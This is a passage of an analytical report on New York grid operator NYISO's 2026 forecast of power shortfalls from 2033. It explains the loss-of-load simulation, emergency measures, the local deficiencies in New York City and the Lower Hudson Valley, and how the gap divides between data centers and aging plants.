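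Fern supports NYISO's view that gas plants without firm contracts are unreliable in severe cold. It is weaker evidence for the 5,400 MW figure, because a gas shortage would not necessarily stop every such plant at once. The figure could also change, since owners can buy firm pipeline service or install oil tanks if they earn enough to justify the cost. Patton and colleagues listed winter fuel contracts among the things that capacity payments support. State regulators expect enough gas and electricity for the winter of 2026–27, but NYISO is concerned about later winters.

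### Emergency help from neighboring grids

In its 2024 assessment, NYISO kept the limit on emergency power from neighboring grids at 3,500 MW in every year. The 2026 assessment introduces yearly cuts to that limit, starting in 2027. No more than 1,500 MW of the emergency power can come from PJM. These limits cover only last-minute help in a shortage, and New York can still import power under ordinary contracts.

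The June 2025 heatwave shows why NYISO might expect less help from neighboring grids. NYISO found that they cut back their cheaper exports to New York because they needed the power themselves. Operators had to buy emergency power, generally at a higher price. Hot weather often covers the whole region, and New York's neighbors also have new data centers to supply.

Even so, a steady cut of 100 MW a year looks more like a planner's rule of thumb than an estimate of what each neighbor will have to spare. Patton and colleagues argued that imports rise when New York pays more, so a forecast that ignores prices may understate them. Their argument is strong for capacity bought in advance, which is what they were writing about, but weaker for emergency power, because a high price on the day can't give a neighbor more power to sell.

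### The Champlain Hudson line

The Champlain Hudson Power Express is a 339-mile cable that brings hydropower from Quebec to Queens, running underground and beneath Lake Champlain and the Hudson River. NYISO counts it at its full 1,250 MW in summer. That makes it one of the largest sources of supply for New York City, and it doesn't depend on the crowded lines from upstate.

The line is also a single cable, so one fault can remove all of that power at once. The loss would equal nearly half of the 2,620 MW that NYISO normally keeps in reserve. The line had an outage in summer 2026, soon after entering service. New equipment often has early faults, so one outage is weak evidence of how the line will perform in the 2030s. However, New York is relying heavily on the line before it has much of an operating record.

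NYISO counts the line at zero for the winter peak. Quebec heats most of its homes with electricity, so it needs its own power most on the coldest days, which are often cold in New York too. The line may still deliver power on milder winter days.

Together with the 5,400 MW of gas plants assumed to have no fuel, this leaves New York with 6,650 MW less supply available at the winter peak than at the summer peak. NYISO forecasts that peak demand in 2027–28 will be 6,770 MW lower in winter than in summer. The drop in supply offsets almost all of the drop in demand, so lower winter demand protects New York much less than one would expect from the peak demand forecasts alone.

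## How the shortfall is calculated

NYISO simulates the grid to estimate how often supply would fall short of demand, then converts the result into megawatts. It can't find the shortfall by subtracting expected demand from expected supply, because both vary from hour to hour. The grid of 2033 would have thousands of megawatts to spare on a mild day with every plant working, but it could run out on the hottest afternoon in decades if several plants had broken down.

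### Thousands of simulated years

The simulation runs on GE MARS (Multi-Area Reliability Simulation), a General Electric program. NYSRC's *New York Control Area Installed Capacity Requirement* (2025), the appendices to a yearly study of how much spare capacity the state needs, describes it in detail. That study looks only one year ahead and has its own inputs, so its figures illustrate the method but are not the ones used in the November forecast.

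The program takes a single year, such as 2033, and steps through it hour by hour, thousands of times. In each hour it does the following:

1. Work out which plants are running, given random breakdowns and the time that repairs take.
2. Add wind and solar output, copied from a randomly chosen recent year.
3. Compare the supply in each zone with that hour's demand.
4. Send spare power to zones that are short, up to the limits of the lines between them.
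5. If a zone is still short, apply the emergency operating procedures one after another. If those aren't enough, record a shortage.

Each plant's odds of a breakdown come from its own record over the previous five years. NYSRC gives the example of a 200 MW unit that spent 5,000 hours of a year at full output, and from there dropped to half output ten times and stopped completely five times. On average, it ran for 333 hours before its output dropped, and two times out of three it could still produce 100 MW. GE MARS draws one random number to determine how long the unit keeps running and another to determine what happens to it next. The program works through the hours in order because a unit that fails on Monday may still be under repair when demand peaks on Tuesday.

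Weather is the other main random factor, so NYSRC tests each simulated year at seven levels of demand and weights the results by the probability of each level. The table shows summer peak demand at each level as a percentage of the forecast peak.

| Demand level | Probability | Zones A to E | New York City | Long Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0.62% | 114% | 109% | 117% |
| 2 | 6.06% | 110% | 105% | 111% |
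| 3 | 24.17% | 105% | 102% | 106% |
| 4 | 38.29% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 5 | 24.17% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| 6 | 6.06% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 7 (lowest) | 0.62% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

The highest level should occur about once in 160 years. New York City's percentages are lower than Long Island's partly because the city's utility, Con Edison, already bases its forecast on a hotter-than-average peak day.

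These levels reflect only uncertainty about the weather. NYSRC leaves out the economy because it matters much less than temperature one year ahead. That reasoning is weaker for 2036, when the number of data centers could be far from today's forecast. NYISO's base case contains a single forecast of large loads, so the simulation assumes that forecast is right and measures only the risk of bad weather and breakdowns.

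Limits on transmission lines can change the result considerably. In the 2026 assessment, the rest of the state can send Long Island up to 1,598 MW through 2029. The limit rises to 3,250 MW in 2030, when NYISO assumes the Propel NY line will be in service. Spare power from elsewhere in the state can then prevent many more shortages on the island.

### Counting the days with a shortage

NYISO uses these simulated years to calculate the loss-of-load expectation, the average number of days a year on which supply would run so short that some customers would lose power. NYSRC set New York's limit at 0.1, or one day in ten years, according to *Affidavit of Yan Huang* (Huang, 2026), a statement to federal regulators by the NYISO manager who oversees the state's capacity requirements.

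The arithmetic is easier to follow for an imaginary island with three power plants. Each can produce 100 MW and is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is out is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.26%. The chance that two or more are out is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%. The chance that all three are out is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The island's year has one very hot day, five hot days and 359 ordinary ones.

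| Type of day | Days a year | Peak demand | Short of power if | Chance on each day | Expected days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hot | 1 | 210 MW | Any plant is out | 14.26% | 0.143 |
| Hot | 5 | 180 MW | Two or more are out | 0.725% | 0.036 |
| Ordinary | 359 | 90 MW | All three are out | 0.0125% | 0.045 |
| Total | 365 | | | | 0.224 |

The island's loss-of-load expectation is 0.224 days a year, more than twice New York's limit. That is about one shortage every four and a half years. Nearly two-thirds of the risk comes from a single day, when demand is too high for two plants to meet.

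If the island adds 10 MW of supply that never fails, the three plants have to provide only 200 MW on the very hot day, so the island runs short only if two of them are out. The total falls to 0.088 days, which is within the limit. Adding about 3% to the island's capacity cuts the risk by 60%. Small changes in supply or demand can matter this much when they determine whether the grid can still meet demand after one more breakdown.

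New York has too many plants, lines and possible demand levels for a formula like this, so GE MARS estimates the average by repeated simulation. In NYSRC's study, the average across 3,000 simulated years was 0.1 days by design, but single years ranged from zero to about 2.7 days. The standard error of the average was about 3%. If NYISO's simulation is similarly precise, random variation alone would be unlikely to raise a result from 0.1 to 0.115, the figure for 2033.

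The choice of inputs is a bigger concern for a result so close to the limit. NYSRC grouped its simulated years by which past year supplied the wind, solar and other output patterns. The average was 0.111 for simulated years based on 2020 and 0.086 for those based on 2022. That difference of 0.025 is partly chance, but it is larger than the 0.015 by which the 2033 forecast exceeds the limit.

### The results for each year

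Popa and Burrell's preliminary results from July 2026 show the risk staying well below the limit until 2031 and then climbing quickly.

| Year | Days with a shortage | Of which in winter | Hours of shortage | Energy not supplied (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 25 |
| 2028 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 34 |
| 2029 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 36 |
| 2030 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 26 |
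| 2031 | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 65 |
| 2032 | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.222 | 170 |
| 2033 | 0.115 | 0.002 | 0.353 | 311 |
| 2034 | 0.182 | 0.012 | 0.600 | 524 |
| 2035 | 0.290 | 0.047 | 0.978 | 877 |
| 2036 | 0.596 | 0.238 | 1.986 | 1,823 |

All the figures are yearly averages. If risk stayed at its 2033 level, the system would have a shortage about once every nine years, and at the 2036 level it would have one about every 20 months. The improvement in 2030 probably comes from the higher limit on power flowing to Long Island, because the island's own margin more than doubles that year.

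The expected loss of energy is small even in 2036. The 1,823 MWh is about 0.001% of the electricity NYISO expects the state to use that year, equivalent to everyone losing power for five and a half minutes. Most years would have no shortage, but a few would have serious ones. On a typical shortage day in 2036, the shortage would last a little over three hours, and supply would fall short by about 920 MW on average.

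The number of days with a shortage understates how much the risk grows. Between 2027 and 2036, that number rises 24-fold, while the energy not supplied rises more than 70-fold because shortages also become larger and longer. New York's limit applies only to the number of days, so a day when the state is short by 50 MW for one hour counts the same as a day when it is short by 2,000 MW for ten hours.

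NYSRC (2025) calculated that a grid exactly at the limit in 2026–27 would fail to supply about 170 MWh a year. In NYISO's forecast, New York reaches that amount in 2032, when it is still within the limit at 0.074 days a year. The two studies use different inputs, but comparing them suggests that a limit on unsupplied energy, rather than days, could have dated the shortfall a year earlier.

Winter risk grows fastest at the end of the period, from 0.047 days in 2035 to 0.238 in 2036, when winter and summer would each exceed the limit on their own. NYISO calculated zero winter risk through 2032, while Huang reported that about 14% of the risk in NYSRC's study for 2026–27 was in winter. The results probably differ mainly because NYSRC removes surplus capacity from the simulation until the risk reaches exactly 0.1, which leaves less supply in winter too. NYISO simulates the supply it expects to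 have, which in the early years is well above the minimum.

### From days to megawatts

A developer can tell little about how much to build from a loss-of-load expectation of 0.596, so NYISO adds imaginary supply to the simulation until the expectation falls to 0.1. This supply is called perfect capacity because it never breaks down or runs out of fuel or charge. In years when the grid is already within the limit, NYISO instead removes capacity until the expectation rises to 0.1. The amount removed is the surplus.

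Popa and Burrell spread the added or removed capacity across the state in proportion to demand.

| Year | Surplus or shortfall (MW of perfect capacity) | Change from previous year (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,900 surplus | |
| 2028 | 1,675 surplus | −225 |
| 2029 | 1,475 surplus | −200 |
| 2030 | 1,975 surplus | +500 |
| 2031 | 1,200 surplus | −775 |
| 2032 | 350 surplus | −850 |
| 2033 | 225 shortfall | −575 |
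| 2034 | 725 shortfall | −500 |
| 2035 | 1,175 shortfall | −450 |
| 2036 | 1,850 shortfall | −675 |

These figures are preliminary, but the final assessment has the same totals for 2033 and 2036, so the totals for the years between probably changed little. The position worsens by 3,825 MW from 2030 to 2036, with over 40% of the decline in 2031 and 2032. NYISO assumes the New York Power Authority's small gas plants are gone by 2031, and it starts deducting capacity for aging plants in 2032.

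Fairly small changes would shift the forecast start of the shortage. An extra 350 MW of demand in 2032 would bring it forward by about a year, and 225 MW of reliable new supply in 2033 would delay it by about a year. By 2036 the gap is too large for one or two projects to close.

The amount needed in 2036 also depends on where the new supply is. If all of it were on Long Island, 1,825 MW would be enough. It would take 1,925 MW in New York City or 2,200 MW in Zone C, which includes Syracuse. No amount in either the westernmost zone or Zone D, on the northern border, would be enough by itself, presumably because the power lines out of those zones would fill up.

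A shortfall of 225 MW seven years ahead is about the size of a routine judgment in setting next year's capacity requirement, while the 1,850 MW shortfall is far larger. Each year NYSRC uses the 0.1 limit to decide how much capacity the state must have above its forecast peak. Its technical study for 2026–27 found that this margin should be 25.3%, with a likely range of 25.0% to 25.5%. Its executive committee adopted 24.5%, according to NYISO's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026). The difference between 25.3% and 24.5% is worth about 250 MW of ordinary power plants. Those 250 MW aren't strictly comparable with the 225 MW shortfall, because ordinary plants break down.

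### The steps before customers lose power

The table shows Popa and Burrell's preliminary results after each emergency step, in the order in which GE MARS applies them.

| Emergency step | Most it can provide in 2036 (MW) | Days still short in 2033 | Days still short in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | | 6.762 | 21.527 |
| Paid cuts by enrolled customers | 593 | 5.193 | 17.102 |
| Manual 5% voltage reduction | 78 | 4.979 | 16.497 |
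| Thirty-minute reserves | 655 | 2.989 | 10.696 |
| Voluntary cuts by industry | 267 | 2.524 | 9.525 |
| Public appeals | 74 | 2.435 | 9.427 |
| Remote-controlled 5% voltage reduction | 488 | 1.810 | 7.614 |
| Emergency imports | 2,500 | 0.200 | 1.216 |
| Part of the ten-minute reserves | 860 | 0.115 | 0.596 |

New York would need emergency measures on an average of about 21.5 days in 2036. Operators first call on customers paid for agreeing to cut their use or run their own generators. They can then lower the voltage, which slightly reduces the power that many appliances draw. They also use reserve supply that can start within thirty minutes. These steps halve the number of days on which supply falls short.

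Appeals to the public help very little in the simulation, partly because they provide only 74 MW. NYSRC also assumes they work at most three times a year, but in the 2036 forecast operators would reach that step on more than nine days.

Emergency imports make by far the biggest difference, cutting the total from 7.6 days to 1.2. The last step uses part of the ten-minute reserves, the supply that can respond fastest, and halves the total to 0.6 days. In NYSRC's version of the simulation, operators keep back 400 MW of these reserves even when customers are losing power, presumably because another failure at that moment could cause a much wider blackout.

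New York depends on these steps even in years with a surplus. Popa and Burrell found that New York would exceed the 0.1 limit every year from 2027 without emergency imports, and as early as 2031 without the ten-minute reserves. NYISO's decision to lower the cap on emergency imports each year therefore strongly affects the result.

NYSRC is more cautious than NYISO about imports in one respect. Its study assumes that the neighbors' hottest days coincide with New York's, and limits their help to 1,470 MW at the highest level of demand and 2,600 MW at the second highest. Popa and Burrell list only one cap for each year, which would be 2,800 MW in 2033. If that cap also applies in the most severe heatwaves, NYISO may be counting on too much help when New York needs it most. The cap is only a maximum, though, because the neighbors' own demand also restricts what they can send in the simulation.

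Most people would notice the forecast increase in emergency measures more easily than the increase in blackouts. In the final assessment, the need for these measures rises from about 3.5 days a year in 2027 to about 21 by 2036, Headwaters Wire reported. Operators have already used some of them, calling on customers to cut their power use on six consecutive days during Winter Storm Fern.

### Why descriptions in the press are only approximate

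A shortage counts only after the two reserve steps have provided up to 1,515 MW, so it is inexact to describe the shortfall as a gap between supply and demand plus required reserves. A grid could fall short of demand plus reserves on many days and still meet the 0.1 limit. For 2032, for example, NYISO forecasts 4.8 days on which the state would need emergency measures but only 0.074 on which customers would lose power.

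The shortfall is also a poor guide to how much power would be missing in a real shortage. In 2033 the state needs 225 MW of perfect capacity, but in an average hour of shortage it would lack about 880 MW. Adding 225 MW would be enough to meet the rule, even though it would prevent only the mildest shortages and make the others a little less severe.

The Post-Journal described supply as "insufficient to reliably meet demand", which is accurate as long as readers notice the word "reliably".

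### What it would take in real plants

No developer can build perfect capacity, so the amount of real supply needed depends on its type. NYISO already converts real capacity to its perfect equivalent for the capacity market. It adds a 100 MW unit of each type to a simulation of the coming year and calculates how much the unit reduces the risk of a shortage. The result is an accreditation factor, the share of the unit's capacity that counts as perfect capacity.

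The table applies the factors in NYISO's *Final Capacity Accreditation Factors for the 2026-2027 Capability Year* (2026) to the two shortfalls. It uses the New York City factor for offshore wind and the Zones A to F factors for all other resources.

| Type of supply | Accreditation factor | To replace 225 MW | To replace 1,850 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas with firm fuel | 100% | 225 MW | 1,850 MW |
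| Eight-hour batteries | 96% | 230 MW | 1,930 MW |
| Four-hour batteries | 85% | 270 MW | 2,190 MW |
| Two-hour batteries | 65% | 350 MW | 2,860 MW |
| Gas without firm fuel | 55% | 410 MW | 3,360 MW |
| Offshore wind | 43% | 530 MW | 4,330 MW |
| Land-based wind | 20% | 1,110 MW | 9,160 MW |
| Solar | 14% | 1,620 MW | 13,360 MW |

The 100% figure for gas plants with firm fuel leaves out breakdowns, which NYISO deducts separately for each plant. If new plants were out of service 5% of the time, it would take about 1,950 MW of them to replace 1,850 MW of perfect capacity. Batteries would also need a small allowance for breakdowns.

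Some of these amounts are much larger than what New York has. NYSRC's study for 2026–27 includes about 2,830 MW of wind, less than a third of the land-based wind in the last column, and only 35 MW of batteries. Closing the 2036 gap with four-hour batteries alone would take more than 60 times that battery capacity, in addition to the storage projects already in the base case.

The conversions are rough because the factors change with the supply mix. NYISO published two sets of factors for 2026–27, one with the Champlain Hudson line in the capacity market and one without it. Including the line lowered the factor for upstate gas plants without firm fuel from 85% to 55%. The simulation assumes that the line delivers power only in summer, so more of the remaining risk falls in winter, when those plants may have no gas. The shift toward winter risk also lowered the factor for solar from 15% to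 14% and raised the factor for land-based wind from 17% to 20%.

Factors can also change from one year to the next. The upstate factor for two-hour batteries fell from 74% in the set that NYISO (2025) published for 2025–26 to 65% a year later, while the factor for four-hour batteries rose from 79% to 85%.

A factor based on one 100 MW unit is especially unreliable for thousands of megawatts of the same technology. The first batteries can cover the few hours when demand is highest, but later ones have to help earlier and later in the day, and some will run out too soon. On the average shortage day in 2036, the shortage would last a little over three hours, which suits a four-hour battery, but some shortages in NYSRC's simulation lasted more than eleven. Solar has a similar problem because more panels add power at midday, while the remaining shortages come increasingly after sunset.

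If winter's share of the risk grows as forecast, solar panels and gas plants without firm fuel will probably count for less than they do now. Closing the 2036 gap would then take even more of them than the table shows.

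## The separate shortfalls in New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley

NYISO found the two local shortages by testing transmission security, the grid's ability to lose a line or generator without cutting off customers. The test models a single day when demand is at its peak and important equipment has just failed, whereas the statewide simulation covers thousands of possible years.

### How the local test works

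For each area, NYISO's planners do the following:

1. Take the area's forecast peak demand in ordinary summer weather.
2. Assume that it loses the two lines or large generators it can least do without, one after the other.
3. Add up what the remaining lines could bring in and what local plants could produce, with an allowance for average breakdowns.
4. Subtract the demand. The result is the area's transmission security margin, and a negative margin is a deficiency.

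Suppose an area has a peak demand of 1,000 MW, many small plants that can produce 600 MW in total, and three lines that can each bring in 250 MW. With everything working, it has 350 MW to spare. If two lines fail, it can get only 850 MW and is 150 MW short. A new 150 MW plant would close the gap, and so would a fourth line. In practice, the line would help only if there were spare power at its other end, which the test assumes.

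New York City has to meet a stricter reliability standard than its neighbors. According to NYISO's *Short-Term Assessment of Reliability* (2025), the grids in the Lower Hudson Valley and on Long Island must withstand two failures that happen at different times. In Con Edison's territory, the main lines must also return to their normal limits after the second failure. Lines can usually carry extra power briefly in an emergency, but Con Edison can't rely on that for long. The city therefore needs more of its own supply than it would under the ordinary standard.

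The local test does not account for how likely the failures are, and it leaves out emergency measures that the statewide simulation includes, so an area can fail it even when blackouts there are unlikely. This happens in 2032, when the state as a whole is within its reliability limit but New York City has a deficiency. But the test also assumes ordinary weather, so in a severe heatwave the city could run short after fewer failures.

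### New York City's margin in 2029

In October 2025 NYISO calculated the city's margin for summer 2029 with and without the new projects then planned, assuming in both cases that the Gowanus and Narrows barges had closed. In the table, we assume that both results are for the high end of the demand range.

| New York City, summer 2029 | MW |
|---|---|
| Margin without new projects | −950 |
| Improvement from new projects | +882 |
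| Margin with new projects | −68 |

The main projects were the Champlain Hudson line (1,250 MW) and Empire Wind, an offshore wind farm (816 MW). They have a combined capacity of 2,066 MW, but the margin improved by less than half of that. Planners probably counted on little wind during a summer peak. Losing the new line may also have become one of the worst outages they test for in the city, which would cancel much of the line's benefit to the margin.

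The 68 MW figure may understate the problem. NYISO calculated a five-hour deficiency totaling 871 MWh, an average of 174 MW. Unless one of the figures is wrong, 68 MW is probably the gap in the hour of highest demand, and the gap is wider at other times, perhaps in the evening as solar output fades. The same may be true of the megawatt figures in the November assessment.

### The final results

The local deficiencies start at different sizes but are almost equal by 2036.

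| | July 2026 (preliminary) | November 2026 (final) |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, first year | About 130 MW in 2031 | About 400 MW in 2032 |
| New York City, 2036 | More than 1,800 MW | About 1,850 MW |
| Lower Hudson Valley, first year | About 300 MW in 2032 | About 130 MW in 2032 |
| Lower Hudson Valley, 2036 | More than 2,000 MW | About 1,950 MW |

Headwaters Wire reported that New York City's shortfall would last seven hours on the peak day of 2032 and fifteen consecutive hours in 2036. A four-hour battery would suit many of the statewide shortfalls but would run out long before the city's ended.

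The final results are slightly better than July's, mainly in the early years, while the outlook for 2036 barely changed. NYISO had presented the July results partly to get updates from utilities and developers on their projects and plans. A change of 130 to 170 MW in supply or demand would be enough to remove the city's 2031 deficiency and shrink the Lower Hudson Valley's in 2032.

The city has enough supply in 2031 but is 400 MW short in 2032, the first year NYISO deducts capacity for aging plants. If the city still has about 60% of the capacity at risk, as in the 2025 calculation, it loses about 1,560 MW to the aging rule by 2036. That loss and the planned closure of small state-owned gas plants together roughly equal the whole 1,850 MW deficiency. The market monitor's objections to the aging rule are therefore very important to the city's result. Data centers matter less here because most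 of the proposed sites are upstate and don't add to the city's peak demand.

The Lower Hudson Valley's deficiency is largely New York City's deficiency measured over a wider area, and Popa and Burrell described it as mainly a worsening of the city's. Lines in the valley also have to carry power from PJM, the neighboring grid operator, to customers of Rockland Electric, a utility in northern New Jersey, which leaves less capacity for New York's own needs.

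### Why the three needs overlap

New supply of 2,000 MW in New York City would probably meet all three of the statewide and local needs for 2036, because a megawatt produced in the city counts toward each one. Adding the three figures together gives 5,650 MW, nearly three times that amount.

Supply outside New York City, even from plants fairly close by, is less useful to the city because the transmission lines into it may already be full. NYISO's *Short-Term Reliability Process Report* (2026) concluded that keeping the Danskammer plant open would help the Lower Hudson Valley but would not ease the city's shortfall.

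New transmission lines could bring more power into the city, but they would not increase the amount available in the state. Con Edison has outlined a plan for about 16 miles of underground cable that would let the city import another 700 to 800 MW, but the company said it could not finish the project before 2035. In the preliminary results, the state is 1,175 MW short that year, so any extra power sent to the city would leave less for the rest of the state.

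Popa and Burrell say there may not be enough upstate supply to solve the local shortfalls with transmission alone. New lines could still work if developers also built enough power plants upstate to supply them.

### How the city came to rely on floating power plants

New York City's supply problem predates the 2026 assessment. In 2023 NYISO found that the city would be short of power from summer 2025, partly because state emissions limits would force some old gas turbines to close. It temporarily kept the Gowanus and Narrows barges running and named the Champlain Hudson line as the permanent solution.

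By October 2025 the barges' owner had given formal notice that it would close them, and two power plants on Long Island were also due to close. NYISO calculated how much power each area would lack if those plants closed and none of the planned projects opened. The ranges reflect different forecasts of demand.

| Summer | New York City deficiency (MW) | Long Island deficiency (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 410–650 | None |
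| 2027 | 440–680 | 39–116 |
| 2028 | 460–790 | 61–138 |
| 2029 | 480–950 | 107–185 |
| 2030 | 500–1,130 | 175–254 |

Soon afterwards, the Long Island Power Authority reported changes to the large customers it expected, and NYISO removed some of them from its forecast. That cut the island's 2030 deficiency by 65 MW, to between 110 and 189 MW. A few decisions about large sites can therefore change a local deficiency by a quarter or more.

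NYISO asked for solutions in November 2025 and received proposals in January 2026. Several could not have helped in time:

- Con Edison's underground cable would not be ready until 2035.
- AlphaGen, which owns the Gowanus and Narrows barges, proposed replacing those at Gowanus with three new ones that could also burn hydrogen. They would have a combined capacity of 819 MW but could not open before mid-2031, and AlphaGen still needed permits and financing.
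- Daroga Power proposed up to 200 MW of small gas-fueled generators at as many as 40 sites, but it did not say where they would be.

The timing of the new Gowanus barges would have suited the 2032 deficiency better than the one in 2026. If all 819 MW counted in the local test, the barges would more than cover the city's 400 MW shortfall in 2032 but still leave it about 1,000 MW short in 2036.

### What NYISO chose in April 2026

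No new plant would be available in time, so NYISO chose mainly to keep old ones running. For New York City, it extended the life of the existing power barges to 1 May 2029. Their combined capacity had already fallen from 672 MW to 608 MW because some of their turbines had stopped working.

NYISO calculated that keeping the barges open without adding any new project could still leave the city 187 MW short for four hours at the 2026 summer peak. This is why the Champlain Hudson line matters so much. *New York ISO's independence is critical when the grid is stressed* (Smith, 2026) discusses the line's outage in summer 2026. If a similar outage coincided with peak demand and the other failures assumed in the test, keeping the barges open would reduce the city's shortfall but not eliminate it.

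The emissions rule allows no further extension for the barges, so summer 2029 will be the first without them unless their owner cuts their emissions. NYISO expected that keeping the barges would also eliminate the Lower Hudson Valley's shortfall in 2027 and 2028, but not in 2029 or 2030.

On Long Island, NYISO chose a plan from the local utility to keep five small turbines available. Two are the Far Rockaway units, which had been due to close but will stay open under a new contract. At the other three, the utility will install equipment that injects water to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions. The five turbines have a combined capacity of 247.5 MW, about 110 MW more than the largest deficiency forecast for 2029, which is 136 MW. NYISO expected a margin of less than 100 MW, probably because it allowed for breakdowns and had raised its demand forecast. It judged that the island could manage without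 the other closing plant, Pinelawn, and allowed it to shut from May 2026.

### Empire Wind and Propel NY

These measures are meant to prevent power shortages until larger projects start operating. The most important of those projects for the downstate area are the Champlain Hudson line, Empire Wind and Propel NY.

Empire Wind will connect to the grid at Gowanus, in Brooklyn. In April 2026 it had its major permits and financing and was under construction, with completion planned for 2027. The main risk was political. The federal government had halted work in 2025 and later let it resume. On 22 December 2025 it ordered another suspension, which also covered Sunrise Wind, a project that will supply Long Island. Together, the two projects have a capacity of 1,740 MW, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). Federal courts blocked the suspension for Empire Wind in January and for Sunrise Wind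 in February while they considered the developers' challenges.

A delay to Empire Wind would hurt the city less than the wind farm's 816 MW capacity suggests. At the current accreditation factor of 43%, the wind farm would count for about 350 MW in the capacity market. It may count for even less in the local test. Even so, 350 MW is nearly as large as the city's forecast shortfall in 2032.

Propel NY is a set of new transmission lines across Long Island, New York City and Westchester County. NYISO originally chose it to carry power from offshore wind farms away from Long Island, but the lines will also let the island import much more power when it runs short. In April 2026 the developers were still obtaining major permits and had not started construction, although they planned to finish in May 2030.

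Propel NY is the main reason that Long Island has no Reliability Need of its own in the November assessment. After allowing for the risk of losing aging plants, NYISO calculated that the island would have a shortfall from 2031 without the new lines. Even with them, the island will need spare power from other parts of the state or neighboring grids.

Delays could also bring the statewide shortage forward. In April 2026 NYISO estimated that if none of the planned projects opened and every plant due to close did so, the state would be 525 MW short in 2030, three years earlier than the shortage it announced in November. The Champlain Hudson line has since entered service, which removes part of that risk, but the offshore wind farms and Propel NY still have to be finished on time.

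## How much of the gap comes from data centers, and whether they could cut it

Data centers account for between 3% and 92% of New York's forecast statewide shortfall in 2036, depending on the method of calculation. By most methods, aging power plants contribute more. But data centers could, in principle, use less power in the few hours when the state is short, and NYISO estimates this would shrink the 2036 gap by more than half. It is much less certain that companies would agree to such cuts or that grid operators could count on them.

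### A ledger of causes

In the preliminary results that Popa and Burrell presented in July 2026, New York's power margin falls by 3,750 MW, from a surplus of 1,900 MW in 2027 to a shortfall of 1,850 MW in 2036. The table lists the changes behind this drop. The figures for data centers, factories and planned retirements come from the final assessment, as Headwaters Wire reported them, and the rest are preliminary.

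| Change by 2036 | MW | Share of listed losses |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers | 1,700 | 22% |
| New factories | 1,000 | 13% |
| Aging plants | 2,600 | 34% |
| Planned retirements | 1,471 | 19% |
| Fewer emergency imports | 900 | 12% |
| Total listed losses | 7,671 | 100% |
| New solar, wind and storage | 6,200 | |

The listed gains and losses don't add up to a swing of only 3,750 MW if every loss counts in full. For that, the new solar, wind and storage would have to be worth about 3,900 MW of perfect capacity, or 63% of their size. That is implausibly high unless most of the new capacity is batteries, because NYISO currently counts upstate solar at 14% of its size and land-based wind at 20%. Some of the losses must therefore count for less than their size, and some probably happen before 2027. The Propel NY transmission line also helps from 2030, but it adds no capacity of its own.

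The table also leaves out growth in ordinary demand from heating, vehicles and everything else, for which Popa and Burrell gave no separate megawatt figure. Their results imply that the state's total electricity use will rise from about 165 TWh in 2033 to 173 TWh in 2036. In an earlier NYISO forecast, large loads added only 4.2 TWh between 2030 and the mid-2030s. Even if all of that increase came after 2033, ordinary demand would account for more than 40% of the growth from 2033 to 2036, when the shortfall is widening fastest.

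According to the Post-Journal, NYISO was already attributing its narrowing margins in 2024 to large loads, along with electrification and the closure of the New York Power Authority's small gas plants, and expected to have virtually no surplus left by 2034. It now expects to be 725 MW short that year. But since 2024 it has also added the deduction for aging plants and lowered its 2034 limit on emergency imports by 800 MW. Either change might be enough to turn a near-zero surplus into a 725 MW shortfall, so the worsening since 2024 is poor evidence that data centers are the main cause.

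### What the drop in 2032 suggests

The surplus falls from 1,200 MW in 2031 to 350 MW in 2032, the largest one-year drop in the forecast. NYISO starts deducting capacity for aging plants in 2032, which probably explains the drop.

The other years give a rough idea of the aging rule's effect. The surplus shrinks by 225 MW in 2028 and 200 MW in 2029, even though large loads grow quickly in those years. It shrinks by 775 MW in 2031, but 517 MW of that comes from the closure of the small gas plants, which leaves about 260 MW from other causes. If other causes also account for about 250 MW in 2032, the aging rule accounts for the remaining 600 MW or so of that year's drop.

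If the 1,200 MW surplus of 2031 shrank by 250 MW a year, it would become a shortfall of only about 50 MW by 2036. By this rough estimate, the aging rule accounts for about 1,800 MW of the 1,850 MW gap.

That is probably too high. New plants offset some of the growth in demand in the late 2020s, and fewer may open in the 2030s. Winter also accounts for more than 60% of the increase in risk between 2035 and 2036, and winter risk depends a good deal on electric heating and the gas supply. If these causes produced a larger yearly decline, the aging rule would account for less.

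The starting date is easier to judge than the size of the gap. The 2033 shortfall is only 225 MW, so removing either the aging rule or the new data centers would probably keep the state within its limit that year. Removing the data centers would probably be enough because most of the growth in large loads comes before 2031.

### Why no cause has a fixed share

If NYISO removed the data centers and the aging rule from its forecast one at a time, how much the gap fell at each step would depend on which it removed first. The table uses the 1,000 MW reduction from NYISO's scenario with flexible data centers and the rough estimate of 1,800 MW for aging plants.

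| Removed first | Credited to data centers | Credited to aging plants |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1,000 MW (54%) | 850 MW (46%) |
| Aging plants | 50 MW (3%) | 1,800 MW (97%) |
| Average of the two | 525 MW (28%) | 1,325 MW (72%) |

Together, the two causes account for about 2,800 MW, which is more than the gap. The share assigned to each therefore depends on which is counted first. The first is assigned as much of the gap as it could close, and the second is assigned the rest. Averaging the results from both orders treats the causes equally, but it doesn't reveal a true share. Adding factories or imports to the comparison would change the average.

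The order of the cuts matters even when neither cause is large enough to close the gap alone, because risk doesn't rise in a straight line with the size of the gap. In NYISO's results, each extra megawatt of supply lowers the risk by roughly the same percentage. Cutting 1,000 MW of need from the 2036 forecast would then lower the risk from about 0.60 days of shortage a year to 0.23. If someone had already found the other 850 MW, the same cut would lower it from 0.26 to 0.10. The 1,000 MW cut therefore prevents more than twice as many days of shortage if it comes first.

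An advocate can therefore choose the share that suits the argument. The data centers' 1,700 MW is 92% of the 1,850 MW gap but 22% of all the listed losses. The 92% figure is more misleading because it implies that New York would have almost no shortfall without data centers, which NYISO's own scenario contradicts.

The effect of changing data centers' demand, with everything else as forecast, matters more for a decision about them than their share of the gap. NYISO tested something close to this.

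### NYISO's flexible data center scenario

If every new data center in the forecast cut its use at peak times, the statewide need for 2036 would fall from about 1,850 MW to 850 MW.

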